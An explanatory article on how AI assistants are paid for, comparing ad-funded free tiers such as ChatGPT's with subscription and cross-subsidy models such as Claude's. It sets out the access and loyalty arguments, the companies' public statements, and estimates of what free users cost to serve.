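# Ad-funded free access versus subscription-only AI assistants

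## The ways to pay for an AI assistant and the two main arguments

An AI assistant is a program that responds to requests in ordinary language, such as requests to draft a letter, explain a blood test, compare two washing machines or write code. It runs on a large language model, a system that has learned from an enormous quantity of text how to continue a given text in a useful way. ChatGPT, made by the American company OpenAI, had more than 1.2 billion weekly users in October 2026, according to the company's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. Claude is made by a competitor, Anthropic. Most people who use ChatGPT pay nothing for it. In January 2026, when ChatGPT had about one billion weekly users, SpaceDaily reported that only a small percentage paid for a subscription.

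Each answer costs the developer money, and people disagree about where that money should come from. Some argue that advertising lets people who cannot pay use capable assistants. Others argue that a company that earns money from advertisers has a reason to put their interests ahead of its users'.

### Why each answer costs money

A language model works on pieces of text called tokens, such as whole words, parts of words and punctuation marks. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives the rule of thumb that 100 tokens make about 75 English words. When someone sends a question, software splits it into tokens, and the model processes them and then produces its reply one token at a time. Running a trained model in this way is called inference. Unlike training, which happens before release, inference is repeated for every request, on expensive chips that use a lot of electricity.

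A 300-word reply is roughly 400 tokens. Many models also generate intermediate reasoning that the user never sees, and OpenAI charges software developers the same rate for those hidden tokens as for visible ones, so a two-line answer can cost more than its length suggests. Long questions and attached files also raise the cost. The cost has "no natural ceiling", as Engadget's *Claude AI* puts it, and a heavy user without limits could cost a developer thousands of dollars.

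A web page, by comparison, costs very little to serve. The Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs Wikipedia, spent $3.12 million on internet hosting in the year to June 2023, according to its audited accounts (2023). People have viewed Wikipedia articles about 508 million times a day on average over the past decade, according to the Pew Research Center. That works out to about 0.002 cents a view, or some 600 views for a cent. This estimate is rough, because the periods differ and the hosting bill leaves out engineers' salaries, but if anything it overstates the cost of one more view, since the server only has to send another copy of an existing page. An assistant has to compute most replies afresh, because few people ask the same thing in the same words after the same conversation.

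*Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026) presents a mathematical model of an assistant's business in which better service always costs more to supply, and each further improvement costs more than the last. Better service can mean a more capable model, more reasoning on each question, or a larger allowance of messages. This departs from economists' usual assumption that extra copies of a digital product cost next to nothing.

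Because use costs money, developers ration it through tiers, which are plans that each have their own price, choice of models, usage limits and advertising policy. In late November 2026, Anthropic's *Plans & pricing* listed six tiers for Claude: Free, Pro, Max, Ultra, Team and Enterprise. A developer can trade any of these features against another. For example, OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) describes how, when the company began showing ads, it let people on the Free tier turn them off without paying, in exchange for fewer messages a day.

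### Four arrangements

AI assistants can be paid for in at least four ways, which differ in who covers the cost of the user's answers. The debate is usually framed as advertising versus subscription. *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines* (2026), for example, a study of AI systems that answer questions directly, is subtitled "Advertising or Subscription?"

| Arrangement | What the user gives | Who covers the remaining cost | Example in 2026 |
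|---|---|---|---|
| Free tier with advertising | Attention to ads | Advertisers, and other customers if ads fall short | ChatGPT Free |
| Free tier that other customers pay for | No money, no attention to ads | Subscribers and businesses | Claude Free |
| Cheap paid tier with advertising | A small fee and attention to ads | Advertisers, and other customers if both fall short | ChatGPT Go |
| No free tier | The full price | Nobody | Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool |

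Investors belong in the third column too, for as long as a company runs at a loss.

Claude is the most often cited example of the subscription alternative, but it also has a free tier. Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think* describes a business that relies on enterprise contracts and paid subscriptions while also keeping a free offering. This is a cross-subsidy, in which paying customers fund the service for free users. Comparisons of ChatGPT and Claude are therefore mostly between a free tier with advertising and a free tier funded by other customers. The term "subscription-only" obscures this, because Claude fits it only in the loose sense of carrying no advertising, not in the strict sense of having no free plan.

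Some AI products, including some of Anthropic's, are subscription-only in the strict sense that people who cannot pay get no access to them. Engadget found that free accounts include the Claude chatbot but not Claude Code or Cowork, an offshoot that carries out tasks on the user's computer.

Go, the cheap plan with ads, is easy to overlook because it doesn't fit the division between free plans with ads and paid plans without them. Go subscribers pay $8 a month in the United States and still see ads. The ads keep the fee down or pay for more use, but they don't replace the fee, so these subscribers are in a different position from people who see ads in exchange for free service.

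*Optimizing Monetization Strategies for Generative AI Firms* (2026) also lists four models: free, free with ads at intervals, a low fee with ads, and a high fee without ads. The list sorts plans by what the user sees. It doesn't identify who pays when a company "offers it for free", which is what much of the dispute is about.

A single tier of one product can also be funded in more than one way. Until February 2026, ChatGPT's free tier had no ads, so subscribers, businesses and investors paid for it, much as Anthropic's customers pay for Claude's. By October, OpenAI had extended ads to 89 countries, but free use elsewhere is still funded the old way. At launch, OpenAI also excluded accounts it believed belonged to minors and conversations about health and politics, so ads shown to adults in other conversations helped pay for this ad-free use.

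Free users may also become subscribers later, which complicates the developer's choice. *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines* models a provider that attaches an ad to a response only if the immediate revenue exceeds what it expects to earn by keeping that user ad-free, through longer use and perhaps an eventual subscription. Such a provider would show ads to some free users but not to others.

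### The access argument

On 16 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would test ads on ChatGPT's Free and Go tiers. On 4 February, Anthropic promised to keep Claude ad-free and backed the promise with a Super Bowl commercial aimed at OpenAI, as Axios' *Anthropic pledges ad-free Claude, with a Super Bowl shot at ChatGPT* (2026) reported the same day. OpenAI's test began in the United States on 9 February.

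OpenAI argued for the change in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) on the grounds that ads would let more people use its tools "with fewer usage limits or without having to pay". The access argument has five steps.

1. Serving people costs money. This follows from how inference works. Fortune (2026) called running the most advanced models "brutally expensive", though the argument requires only that the cost per user be too large for a developer to ignore.

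2. Many people cannot pay. The number who *do not* pay is easy to observe and very large. It mixes people for whom a subscription is out of reach with people who could afford one and don't think it worth the money. Both groups would lose something if free service disappeared, but someone in the first group has no way to buy it back.

3. Advertising brings in enough. On a demanding reading, ads must cover the whole cost of the users who see them. On a more modest one, they must bring in enough that the developer gains by offering free users more than it otherwise would. Either way the sum has to work for the people in step 2, and advertisers pay for the attention of people who are likely to buy things.

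4. The money goes into better free service. Advertising income arrives in the same accounts as everything else, and a developer could spend it on training the next model. For this step to hold, free users must end up with something they would not have had: higher limits, a better model, or a free tier that would otherwise have closed.

5. No other source would do as well. OpenAI itself has three others, namely consumer subscriptions, contracts with businesses, and fees from developers who build on its models, as OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* lists them. Without this last step the argument shows only that advertising is one possible way to pay for free access.

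Ji and colleagues give steps 3 and 4 a precise form. They imagine a single company that sells plans to people who value good answers to different degrees. Call a person's valuation θ, a number between 0 and 1. The company cannot see θ, so it has to design plans and let people choose. Its difficulty is that improving a cheap plan tempts customers away from the expensive one, and to keep them it must lower the expensive plan's price. The gain from serving a person of type θ, after subtracting this loss, is the "virtual value":

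v(θ) = θ − (1 − F(θ)) / f(θ)

Here F(θ) is the share of people who value the service less than θ, and f(θ) is the density of people at θ. The more people there are above θ, the more revenue the company risks by serving people at θ well.

If valuations are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then F(θ) = θ and f(θ) = 1, so v(θ) = 2θ − 1, which is negative for everyone below one half. A company funded only by subscriptions would leave the lower half of the population with no useful service, even though all of them would benefit from the assistant. If advertising pays the company 0.2 for each unit of service quality, and we ignore how much the ads annoy people, the company gains from serving anyone for whom 2θ − 1 + 0.2 is positive. The cut-off then falls from 0.5 to 0.4, so an additional one in ten people gets an assistant.

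The figure of 0.2 is only an illustration. Ji and colleagues assume, but do not measure, that better answers make the advertising beside them more valuable. They also start from a company with no free tier, which supplies nothing to people below the cut-off, and this affects how widely their result applies. When the comparison is with a company that already funds a free tier with other customers' money, the access argument has to rely on step 5.

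### The loyalty argument

People who make the loyalty argument can accept that answers cost money and that many users cannot pay. They worry about how advertising income affects the company that receives it and, through the company, the assistant. This argument also has five steps.

1. Advertising gives the developer an interest in what users buy and how long they stay. Advertisers commonly pay for views and clicks. A conversation that drifts towards something purchasable is therefore worth more to the developer, and so is one that goes on long enough to carry another ad. Anthropic's example is a user who mentions trouble sleeping. An assistant without advertising has only the possible causes to consider, such as stress or habits; for one with advertising, there is also the chance of a sale. The interest in time spent arises even if the ads sit in a separate box and have no effect on the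 answer.

2. That interest reaches the product. A company can want something without its assistant acting on it, so there has to be a route from one to the other. The developer might influence which products an answer names and in what order, or the goals that engineers set in training, or features that invite one more question. OpenAI has a rule against the most direct route, which it calls answer independence: ads do not influence what ChatGPT answers. Willison (2026), a blogger who follows language models closely, named influence on the answers as the biggest worry about ads. Willison also noticed that a mock-up in OpenAI's announcement had a button for chatting with the advertiser's own bot, where the advertiser could presumably shape the replies at will.

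3. Users cannot see it. A search engine returns a list, and a reader can skip the entries marked as ads and compare the rest. An assistant gives one reply in continuous prose. As of May 2026, according to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026), the companies' official documents described clearly labelled sponsored units. A label of that kind identifies the box under the answer as an ad. It gives the reader no help in judging whether the answer above it leans, because for that the reader would need the reply that the same assistant would have given had its developer earned nothing from ads.

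4. Rules against it do not last. Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI over the ads in February, wrote that the company was building an economic engine with "strong incentives to override its own rules", in words that Tech Brew (2026) quoted. Anthropic argues similarly that advertising tends to spread through a company once revenue targets depend on it. This is a prediction about years to come. A developer could keep every one of its rules today and the prediction might still come true.

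5. Subscription income creates no comparable interest. A subscriber pays the developer directly and can cancel, so the developer earns by being worth the fee. The important word is "comparable". A company that sells subscriptions also wants people to stay, and to move up to dearer plans. The claim is that these wishes conflict with the user's interests less often, or less seriously, than an advertiser's would.

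Step 1 alone implies that any advertising income gives a developer a reason to favour advertisers. Showing that this incentive leads to actual harm also requires steps 2 to 4, and concluding that an assistant should be funded by subscriptions requires step 5 as well. So a person can accept that the incentive exists and still think that labels and rules will control it.

Accepting one argument doesn't require rejecting the other. Hitzig accepted part of each. In passages that Futurism quotes from the resignation essay, Hitzig denies that ads are immoral and grants that AI is expensive to run and that ads can be a critical source of revenue, but still objects to OpenAI's strategy. If both arguments are sound, advertising gives some people access but makes the assistant less loyal to everyone who sees the ads. The arguments conflict most directly over the free tier that other customers pay for.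 Step 5 of the access argument fails if subscribers and businesses can fund free service that is as good as ad-funded service and reaches as many people, while step 5 of the loyalty argument fails if pursuing subscribers distorts an assistant as badly as pursuing advertisers does.

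## What the developers have said and how each earns its money

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, stated the loyalty argument plainly almost two years before ChatGPT carried its first ad. Anthropic made much the same case in February 2026, and Altman called the commercials that went with it dishonest. Each company was defending a business it already had or was about to start, so their statements need checking against their products and income.

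### OpenAI's change of mind

Altman said at Harvard's Memorial Church on 1 May 2024 that he hated ads, and called this "a personal bias". He also argued that ads "fundamentally misalign a user's incentives with the company providing the service" (quoted in DT Next's *For whose sake*). He called the combination of ads and AI "uniquely unsettling" and said ads would be a "last resort for us as a business model" (quoted in Tangermann's *Sam Altman Is Spiraling*). Tubefilter's *OpenAI’s CEO said ads were a “last resort” business model* (2026) dates the talk to October 2024, but Harvard Magazine (2024) covered it in May 2024, and The Irish Times' *What do ads on ChatGPT tell us about the AI race?* (2026) also gives May.

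Altman had left room for ads before he called them a last resort. In remarks made when Google's Gemini assistant was still called Bard, he "wouldn't say never" to ads and thought they might be a plausible way to serve people who had no other means of access, according to B&T's *AI Has Put World In Danger, But We Might Take Ads*. He also said he liked subscriptions. B&T pointed out that Microsoft's Bing search engine, which used OpenAI's software, was already showing ads based on what people typed. Another company was therefore already combining ads with AI when Altman called the combination unsettling at Harvard.

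In 2024, Altman preferred that "rich" people pay, Tubefilter reports. For a company with a large free tier, that amounts to the cross-subsidy Anthropic relies on today. Altman also said that year that he liked that people who pay "know the answers they're getting are not influenced by advertisers", according to Search Engine Land. In March 2025, he was still dismissing traditional ads but had an idea for a different kind. He later said there was probably "some cool ad product" that would be a net win for the user, but admitted he did not yet know what it was.

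The launch then slipped. OpenAI declared a "code red" on 2 December 2025 and told staff to concentrate on improving its product, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI finally pulls trigger on ChatGPT ads after monthslong delay* (2026). During the same month, reports circulated that OpenAI's models might favour sponsored content inside answers. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, responded to that worry in the announcement of 16 January 2026, which OpenAI built around five principles:

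- *Mission alignment*: OpenAI pursues advertising only in support of its mission, which is for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human abilities, to benefit everyone.
- *Answer independence*: ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers, and they are always separate and clearly labelled.
- *Conversation privacy*: OpenAI keeps conversations private from advertisers and never sells them users' data.
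- *Choice and control*: users can turn off personalization and clear the data used for ads, and OpenAI will always offer a way to avoid ads, including an ad-free paid tier.
- *Long-term value*: OpenAI does not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT, and it puts users' trust and experience ahead of revenue.

The first of these states a purpose and forbids nothing. The other four are real constraints, and each answers part of the loyalty argument. Simo did not dispute Altman's 2024 diagnosis. The announcement's reply is that by starting its ad platform with such rules, OpenAI "can align our incentives with what people want from ChatGPT", so the company was relying on the rules to counteract the incentive.

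OpenAI's privacy principle keeps conversations from advertisers, but OpenAI itself uses them to sell advertising. When the test began, it matched ads to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and the user's earlier reactions to ads. OpenAI described the ban on ads for minors and near talk of health or politics as a condition of the test, not as one of its five principles, and said it would "expand responsibly as safeguards mature".

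OpenAI also changed its wording within a month. The launch post of 9 February has the same five headings, but the text under "Long-term value" no longer includes the promise not to optimize for time spent, and instead describes how ads help people discover products while they weigh up a decision. The post ends with a list of what "will always remain true", which covers independent answers, private conversations and user control. OpenAI did not retract the January promise, and leaving a sentence out of one post proves little. Still, of all the promises, this one bears most directly on a developer's interest in longer conversations.

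On 26 March OpenAI reported, without giving figures, that ads had made no difference to its measures of consumer trust and that users rarely dismissed them. It then took the ads to Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and by 11 August it had added Britain, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea.

Before it introduced ads, OpenAI had grown very fast on subscriptions and on fees from businesses and developers. Sarah Friar, its chief financial officer, put its annualized revenue at $2 billion in 2023, $6 billion in 2024 and more than $20 billion in 2025. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, Friar (2026) called the free tier "ad- and commerce-supported" three weeks before the first ad appeared.

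Friar gave two justifications for ads within a few days. In the post, Friar said ads are valuable because people "close to a decision" welcome relevant options. At the World Economic Forum in Davos on 21 January, Friar described ads as a way to bring AI to everyone, "not for the benefit of humanity who can pay" (Bloomberg, *OpenAI CFO Defends Ads in ChatGPT as ‘Strong Business Model’*, 2026). The first justification is about shoppers and the second is about people who cannot afford a subscription. Some people are in both groups, since someone who cannot spare a monthly fee still buys food and shoes. The more the groups overlap, the more advertisers will pay towards free access for people who cannot afford a subscription.

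### Anthropic's promise and its exceptions

Anthropic's post of 4 February objects to ads in assistants on the grounds that people reveal more in an open-ended conversation than in a search query. Anthropic found in its own analysis that "an appreciable portion" of conversations with Claude were sensitive or deeply personal, but it did not publish the share. OpenAI's exclusion of health and politics addresses part of this objection, for as long as the exclusion lasts.

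A less familiar argument in the post is that a system built around advertising could behave in ways nobody predicted, because developers do not yet understand well how a model turns the goals they set for it into particular behaviour. This argument is strongest if advertising results feed into training. OpenAI's second principle appears to rule that out, since under it answers are optimized only for helpfulness. The same uncertainty would apply to any other commercial goal trained into a model, including keeping subscribers.

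Anthropic objects even to ads in a separate box, because they also reward longer use, and the most useful exchange "might be a short one". OpenAI acknowledged the same danger in its January promise on time spent, accepting that a developer with ads needs a rule against encouraging longer use.

In the post, Anthropic makes several concessions that the publicity around it left out. It accepts that advertising helps people find products and lets email and social media be free, and that an advertiser's aims and a user's "may often align". It grants that more transparent or opt-in advertising, where users choose to see sponsored content, might avoid some of its concerns. It calls its decision "a choice with tradeoffs", adds that other AI companies "might reasonably reach different conclusions", and promises to be transparent about its reasons if it needs to revisit the policy. The concession on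 opt-in advertising brings the companies closer than their quarrel suggests, although ChatGPT's ads are opt-out, and free users who turn them off get fewer messages.

Anthropic promised that users will see no sponsored links beside their conversations, that advertisers will not influence Claude's responses, and that the responses will contain no product placements users did not ask for. In the same post, Anthropic also looks forward to Claude handling purchases and bookings from start to finish if the user starts the process. It does not say whether it might take a commission from the seller. A commission would give Anthropic an interest in which seller the user bought from, even when the user had asked for help with buying. So the claim that Claude's "only incentive is to give a helpful answer" depends on a commercial policy that Anthropic does not specify in the post, and it leaves out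 the company's own wish to sell subscriptions.

Anthropic committed itself to much less on access than on ads. It said that it invests in smaller models to keep the free offering "at the frontier of intelligence", offers nonprofits a large discount, and had taken AI tools and training to educators in more than 60 countries. It also said it might consider cheaper plans and regional prices where there was clear demand. None of this sets how much a free user gets, so Anthropic could cut the free plan to a few messages a day without breaking its promise about ads.

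### The Super Bowl commercials and Altman's reply

*OpenAI vs. Anthropic Super Bowl ad clash* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent millions of dollars on its first Super Bowl campaign, a set of satirical commercials with the headings "Deception", "Betrayal", "Treachery" and "Violation". Each ended with the line "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude." In one, a man asks a trainer how to get a six-pack quickly. The trainer answers like a chatbot, asks for personal details to tailor a workout plan, and then slips in an ad for a brand of insoles, with a discount code.

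None of Anthropic's commercials named OpenAI, and Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, said on television that the campaign was not about OpenAI or "any other company other than us". That is hard to believe because the slogan contrasts Claude with AI products that are about to carry ads, and OpenAI had announced its ads less than three weeks before Anthropic's post.

Altman replied on 4 February, after the commercials had gone online, in a long post that Tom's Guide's *'So clearly dishonest'* (2026) reprints. He called the commercials funny but "clearly dishonest", saying that OpenAI's most important principle ruled out exactly what they showed. Altman was right about the format. OpenAI had announced labelled ads below the answer, whereas the trainer's plug is an unlabelled part of the answer, in the same voice. In its own post, Anthropic carefully distinguishes the two kinds of ad and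 argues against both, but the trainer commercial shows only the worse kind. The commercial may prove right or wrong as a forecast of where ad-funded assistants will end up, but viewers couldn't tell that it was a forecast.

Altman added that OpenAI is "not stupid" and knows its users would reject such ads. This is a fair point about anything as blatant as the insoles, but it is less reassuring about answers with a bias too slight for users to notice and reject.

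Altman also made two factual claims in the reply about who uses each product. One was that more Texans use ChatGPT for free "than total people use Claude in the US". He gave no count for either group. About one American in eleven lives in Texas, so if Texans use ChatGPT at the national rate, the claim means that ChatGPT had at least eleven times as many free users in the United States as Claude had users of every kind. Goldman reports that ChatGPT had more than 800 million users worldwide at the time and describes Anthropic as smaller by user count, so a ratio of that size is believable but unconfirmed. If the claim is true, OpenAI has far more free users to pay for, but the claim doesn't show how many of them could not afford a subscription.

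The other claim, that Anthropic "serves an expensive product to rich people", is misleading about who can use Claude. Claude has a free plan, and in February 2026 its basic paid plan cost $20 a month in the United States, the same as ChatGPT Plus. But the claim has some basis, because Anthropic had no equivalent of OpenAI's $8 Go plan, gave free users no access to Claude Code, and gets much of its income from companies. Altman softened the claim in his next sentence by saying that OpenAI sells to rich people too, which was the plan he had described at Harvard.

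Altman also accused Anthropic of wanting to tell other companies "what their business models can be". Anthropic's post says nearly the opposite, that reasonable companies can reach different conclusions.

### Google, Microsoft and the rest

Between December 2025 and April 2026, Google went from denying plans for ads in its Gemini app to saying it was open to them. On 8 December, after a report that Google had briefed advertisers on ads in Gemini for 2026, its head of global ads, Dan Taylor, denied the story. He said the app had no ads and that there were "no current plans to change that", according to PPC Land's *Google denies Gemini ads despite advertiser briefings on 2026 rollout*. Marketers noticed the word "current", but Taylor repeated in January that there were no plans. On 29 April, Google's chief business officer, Philipp Schindler, told investors that a format which worked in AI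 Mode, the conversational version of Google Search, "would transfer successfully to Gemini app", as Shopifreaks' *Google says it is open to putting ads in standalone Gemini app* (2026) reported. He added that "we're not rushing anything here", according to Android Central's *Google flips the script, reportedly considers putting ads in Gemini app*.

By the end of November, Google was hiring an engineering director to build ads into the Gemini app. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism found the job listing, which describes models that would combine clues from several messages to work out when someone might want to buy something. *Google Gemini job listing details plans for ads based on chat context* (Horne, 2026) reported on 7 December that, after the Bureau got in touch, Google changed the job title from "GeminiApp Ads" to "GeminiApp Monetization" but left the description unchanged. The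 listing also calls for paid content to be safe and clearly distinguishable. Google has given no launch date, and it is not known whether paying subscribers would see the ads.

Google makes most of its money from ads in Search and on YouTube, which earned $66.8 billion of the $87 billion in revenue from its services in the third quarter of 2025 (PYMNTS, *Pichai Says Gemini App Has 650 Million Downloads*). Search revenue grew 19% in the first quarter of 2026 (Pichai, 2026, *Q1 2026 earnings call*) and 17% in the second (Pichai, 2026, *Q2 2026 earnings call*). Growth then slowed to 12%, and Google told investors that AI Mode earns less than ordinary search. Two weeks later, a single AI Mode answer carried four sponsored placements (Rijo, 2026, *Google AI Mode gains local retailer ads after Search growth slows*). In October, Google had also changed its privacy policy so that information from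 a user's connected Gmail, Photos and Drive can shape the ads in AI Mode (Osmundson, 2026, *Google Privacy Update Lets Connected Apps Shape AI Mode Ads*). The Gemini app, still without ads, had passed one billion monthly users (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*).

Microsoft's Copilot assistant has shown sponsored listings below its answers since 2023, three years before Anthropic's slogan about ads coming to AI. Microsoft told EMARKETER that clickthrough rates on these ads were 153% higher than in traditional search (*Google’s eyes long-rumored Gemini ad debut*).

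The positions of three other developers date from 2025 and early 2026, and plans in this market can change within months. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced in October 2025 that it would use people's conversations with its Meta AI assistant to choose the ads they see on its other services. Elon Musk, whose company xAI has since become SpaceXAI, told advertisers in August 2025 that they would be able to pay to appear in the Grok assistant's suggestions, and gave the cost of chips as a reason. Perplexity, which makes an AI search assistant, started selling sponsored follow-up questions in November 2024 but was phasing ads out by February 2026 because its executives feared that users would begin to doubt the answers.

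| Developer and assistant | Position on advertising | Main source of income | Free tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, ChatGPT | Ads on the Free and Go plans since February 2026 | Subscriptions, and fees from businesses and developers | Yes, with ads |
| Anthropic, Claude | No ads; promise of February 2026, open to revision | Contracts with businesses, and subscriptions | Yes, without ads |
| Google, Gemini app | No ads yet; hiring to build them in late 2026 | Ads in Search and on YouTube | Yes, without ads so far |
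| Microsoft, Copilot | Sponsored listings below answers since 2023 | Business software and cloud computing | Yes, with ads |
| Meta, Meta AI | Conversations inform ads on its other services (October 2025) | Ads on Facebook and Instagram | Yes |
| SpaceXAI, Grok | Paid placement planned (August 2025) | Satellite internet and rocket launches, through SpaceX | Yes |
| Perplexity | Phasing ads out (February 2026) | Subscriptions | Yes |

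### How far the business explains the position

The two companies that argued in public each took a position that closely fits how they earn money. Altman said that OpenAI has a "differently-shaped problem" from Anthropic's, and he is right. OpenAI has an enormous number of users who pay nothing, so even a small income from each adds up. Anthropic has fewer free users and sells mainly to businesses, so it gave up little by renouncing ads, and it gained a selling point with customers who worry about where their confidential work goes.

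Other companies' policies on ads match their main source of income less closely, so that income evidently doesn't dictate policy. Microsoft earns most of its money from software and cloud services and was early to put ads in its assistant. Google, the company with the most experience of selling ads, has kept them out of the Gemini app so far. Perplexity tried ads and changed its mind.

Google's Search ads help pay for the people who use Gemini for free, so Gemini is already partly ad-funded, though indirectly. Internal Google notes released by the U.S. Department of Justice show how the company's interest in ad revenue could also influence Gemini's behavior. One executive wanted to start earning from ads in Gemini as soon as possible, because "writing is on the wall" for search traffic. The participants also discussed "when Gemini should kick back to Search", where Google shows ads. The notes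 do not establish that Google ever tuned Gemini to send people to Search for revenue. But a developer with a large advertising business has a reason to steer people towards it whether or not its assistant displays ads, and Meta's use of conversations to target ads on Instagram raises a similar difficulty. A promise to keep ads out of the chat window therefore means more from a company that sells no advertising.

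It would have suited Anthropic to say that ads corrupt assistants, and OpenAI to say that ads widen access, whether or not these claims are true. Each company's word is therefore almost no evidence for its own position, but the companies' motives don't weaken their arguments. For example, if advertising brings in enough to give people without money a better assistant, it does so regardless of how much OpenAI wanted the revenue.

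Statements that the companies made against their own interest, or did not expect outsiders to read, are more informative than their other statements. Anthropic had nothing to gain by granting that opt-in ads might be acceptable, or that a reasonable company could choose differently, so those admissions are better evidence than its slogan. The Google notes are better evidence than Taylor's denial. Altman's Harvard remarks are weaker evidence than they look, since OpenAI was selling subscriptions in 2024 and a dislike of ads suited it well. But after those remarks, OpenAI cannot plausibly say that it failed to see the conflict of interest. It now asks users to trust that its principles will contain that conflict.

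## What it costs to serve someone who does not pay

A typical free ChatGPT user cost OpenAI between $3 and $7 in 2025, according to the best outside estimates. The access argument starts from the claim that serving people costs too much for a developer to ignore. The cost of one user is easy to ignore, but OpenAI had several hundred million free users, and some cost far more than the average.

### Building the cost from its parts

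A free user's cost depends on how many messages the person sends, how many tokens each message takes and what the tokens cost:

monthly cost = messages × (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price) + extras

A model reads input tokens and generates output tokens. The input is usually much longer than the user's latest question, because the model also reads the earlier conversation and the developer's standing instructions. Long reasoning, web searches and images are extra costs.

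Output tokens cost the most, according to *Anthropic Subscriptions Offer 5x+ More Value Than OpenAI* (Megalaa, Kan and Patel, 2026), a survey of plan limits by the research firm SemiAnalysis. Text from earlier turns costs very little to reread if the developer has stored it in processed form. The calculations below ignore that discount, so they tend to overstate the cost.

The calculation uses 2025 prices so that the result can be checked against OpenAI's accounts for that year. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it charged software developers 25 cents per million input tokens and $2 per million output tokens for the small version, GPT-5 mini, and five times as much for the full model. The other figures in the table are assumptions: both people get the small model, a web search costs 1 cent, an image costs 4 cents, and a long piece of reasoning takes 5,000 hidden tokens, which cost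 1 cent.

| | Light user | Heavy user |
|---|---|---|
| Messages a month | 30 | 600 |
| Input tokens per message | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Output tokens per message | 400 | 1,000 |
| Cost of ordinary messages | $0.03 | $1.80 |
| Long reasoning | 2 answers, $0.02 | 60 answers, $0.60 |
| Web searches | 3 searches, $0.03 | 100 searches, $1.00 |
| Images | 1 image, $0.04 | 30 images, $1.20 |
| Total a month at list prices | $0.12 | $4.60 |
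| Total a year at list prices | $1.46 | $55 |

One ordinary message from the light user costs about a tenth of a cent. The heavy user sends 20 times as many messages but costs 38 times as much, because this person uses the extras more often and each message requires the model to process more text and write a longer answer. Extras account for most of the cost of serving each user. If both used the full model instead, the light user would cost about $4 a year and the heavy user about $170.

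Video costs far more than any of this. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that some 330 million clips from the Sora 2 video app cost OpenAI roughly $250 million, or about 75 cents a clip. At the list price of 10 cents a second, a ten-second clip costs as much as 950 of the light user's ordinary messages. OpenAI shut Sora down in 2026, according to TechSpot.

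List prices overstate what an answer costs the developer because they include the developer's profit. Muppidi reported in *OpenAI Is Getting More Efficient at Running Its AI, Internal Financials Show* that in October 2025 OpenAI kept about 70% of its revenue after paying to run models for its paying users, up from 52% at the end of 2024 and about 35% in January 2024. This share averages over subscriptions and developers' fees, so it is only a rough guide to the profit in any one price. If costs are 30% of list prices, the light user costs OpenAI about 44 cents a year and the heavy user about $17.

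The average cost per free user then depends mostly on how many are heavy users. If one in ten is, the average is about $2 a year, and that tenth accounts for four fifths of the total cost. If one in five is, the average is about $3.70. A developer can therefore save a lot of money with usage limits that most free users never reach.

### OpenAI's company-wide figures

The cost per free user can be checked against OpenAI's total spending, without guessing how people use the product. *An Eye on OpenAI* (Rolfes, 2026), an analyst's note from the data firm PitchBook, puts the cost of inference for free users at about $2.9 billion for 910 million people, or about $3.20 each a year (27 cents a month). Rolfes attributes the estimate to a news report and doesn't show how it was calculated. The number of people is also slightly too high, since the same note reports 905 million weekly ChatGPT users,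 including 55 million who pay.

Sevilla and colleagues estimate a higher total. They start from press reports that OpenAI spent more than $8 billion on inference in 2025, about $4.5 billion of it on paying users. That leaves around $4 billion for users who don't pay, or 40% to 50% of inference spending.

Dividing $4 billion by the number of free users at the end of the year underestimates the cost per free user, because ChatGPT grew so fast. Rolfes gives figures of 400 million weekly users in February 2025 and 920 million a year later. A reasonable guess is that ChatGPT averaged about 600 million free users over 2025.

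| Estimate | Cost of free use | Free users | Cost per user a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolfes, as published | $2.9 billion | 910 million | $3.20 |
| Rolfes, without the paying users | $2.9 billion | 850 million | $3.40 |
| Sevilla and colleagues, users at the end of 2025 | $4 billion | 850 million | $4.70 |
| Sevilla and colleagues, average users over 2025 | $4 billion | 600 million | $6.70 |

These estimates range from $3.20 to $6.70, compared with about $2 and $3.70 for the two averages built from parts. Changing any of the assumptions would change those averages, so they show at most that a few dollars a year is plausible. Weekly counts also leave out people who open ChatGPT only once or twice a month, and including them would lower the average.

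The research firm Sacra projects that OpenAI will spend $14.1 billion on inference in 2026, up from $8.4 billion in 2025. If free users still account for 40% to 50% of that and number about 1.1 billion, each will cost between $5 and $6.50 this year.

These sums are large, but they are not the main reason OpenAI loses money. Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* reports figures from the company's audited accounts, which the Financial Times verified. In 2025, OpenAI took in $13.07 billion, spent $19.18 billion on research and development alone, and had an operating loss of $20.92 billion. If it had turned away every free user and kept every paying one, it would still have lost about $17 billion. It would also have given up the free users who would later have subscribed.

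OpenAI still spends far more than it earns, and investors cover the difference. In the third quarter of 2026, it had revenue of $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026).

### Where free use appears in the accounts

OpenAI's "cost of revenue" for 2025 was $7.5 billion, according to its audited accounts. This normally covers what a company spends on supplying its customers, and inference would be the largest part of it. But a company can treat a free tier as a way to recruit subscribers and record the cost under sales and marketing, as a shop might with free samples.

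Sevilla and colleagues think OpenAI counts inference for free users as sales and marketing. They noticed that press reports put its sales and marketing spending at only $300 million in 2024, while a later report put it at $2 billion in the first half of 2025, nearly double the total for all of 2024. That implies a 2024 total of just over $1 billion, which conflicts with the earlier figure unless the later report counted something large that the earlier ones left out. Inference for free users is the obvious candidate. The audited figures Zitron obtained fit this explanation, since they show sales and marketing of $1.11 billion in 2024 and $5.73 billion in 2025.

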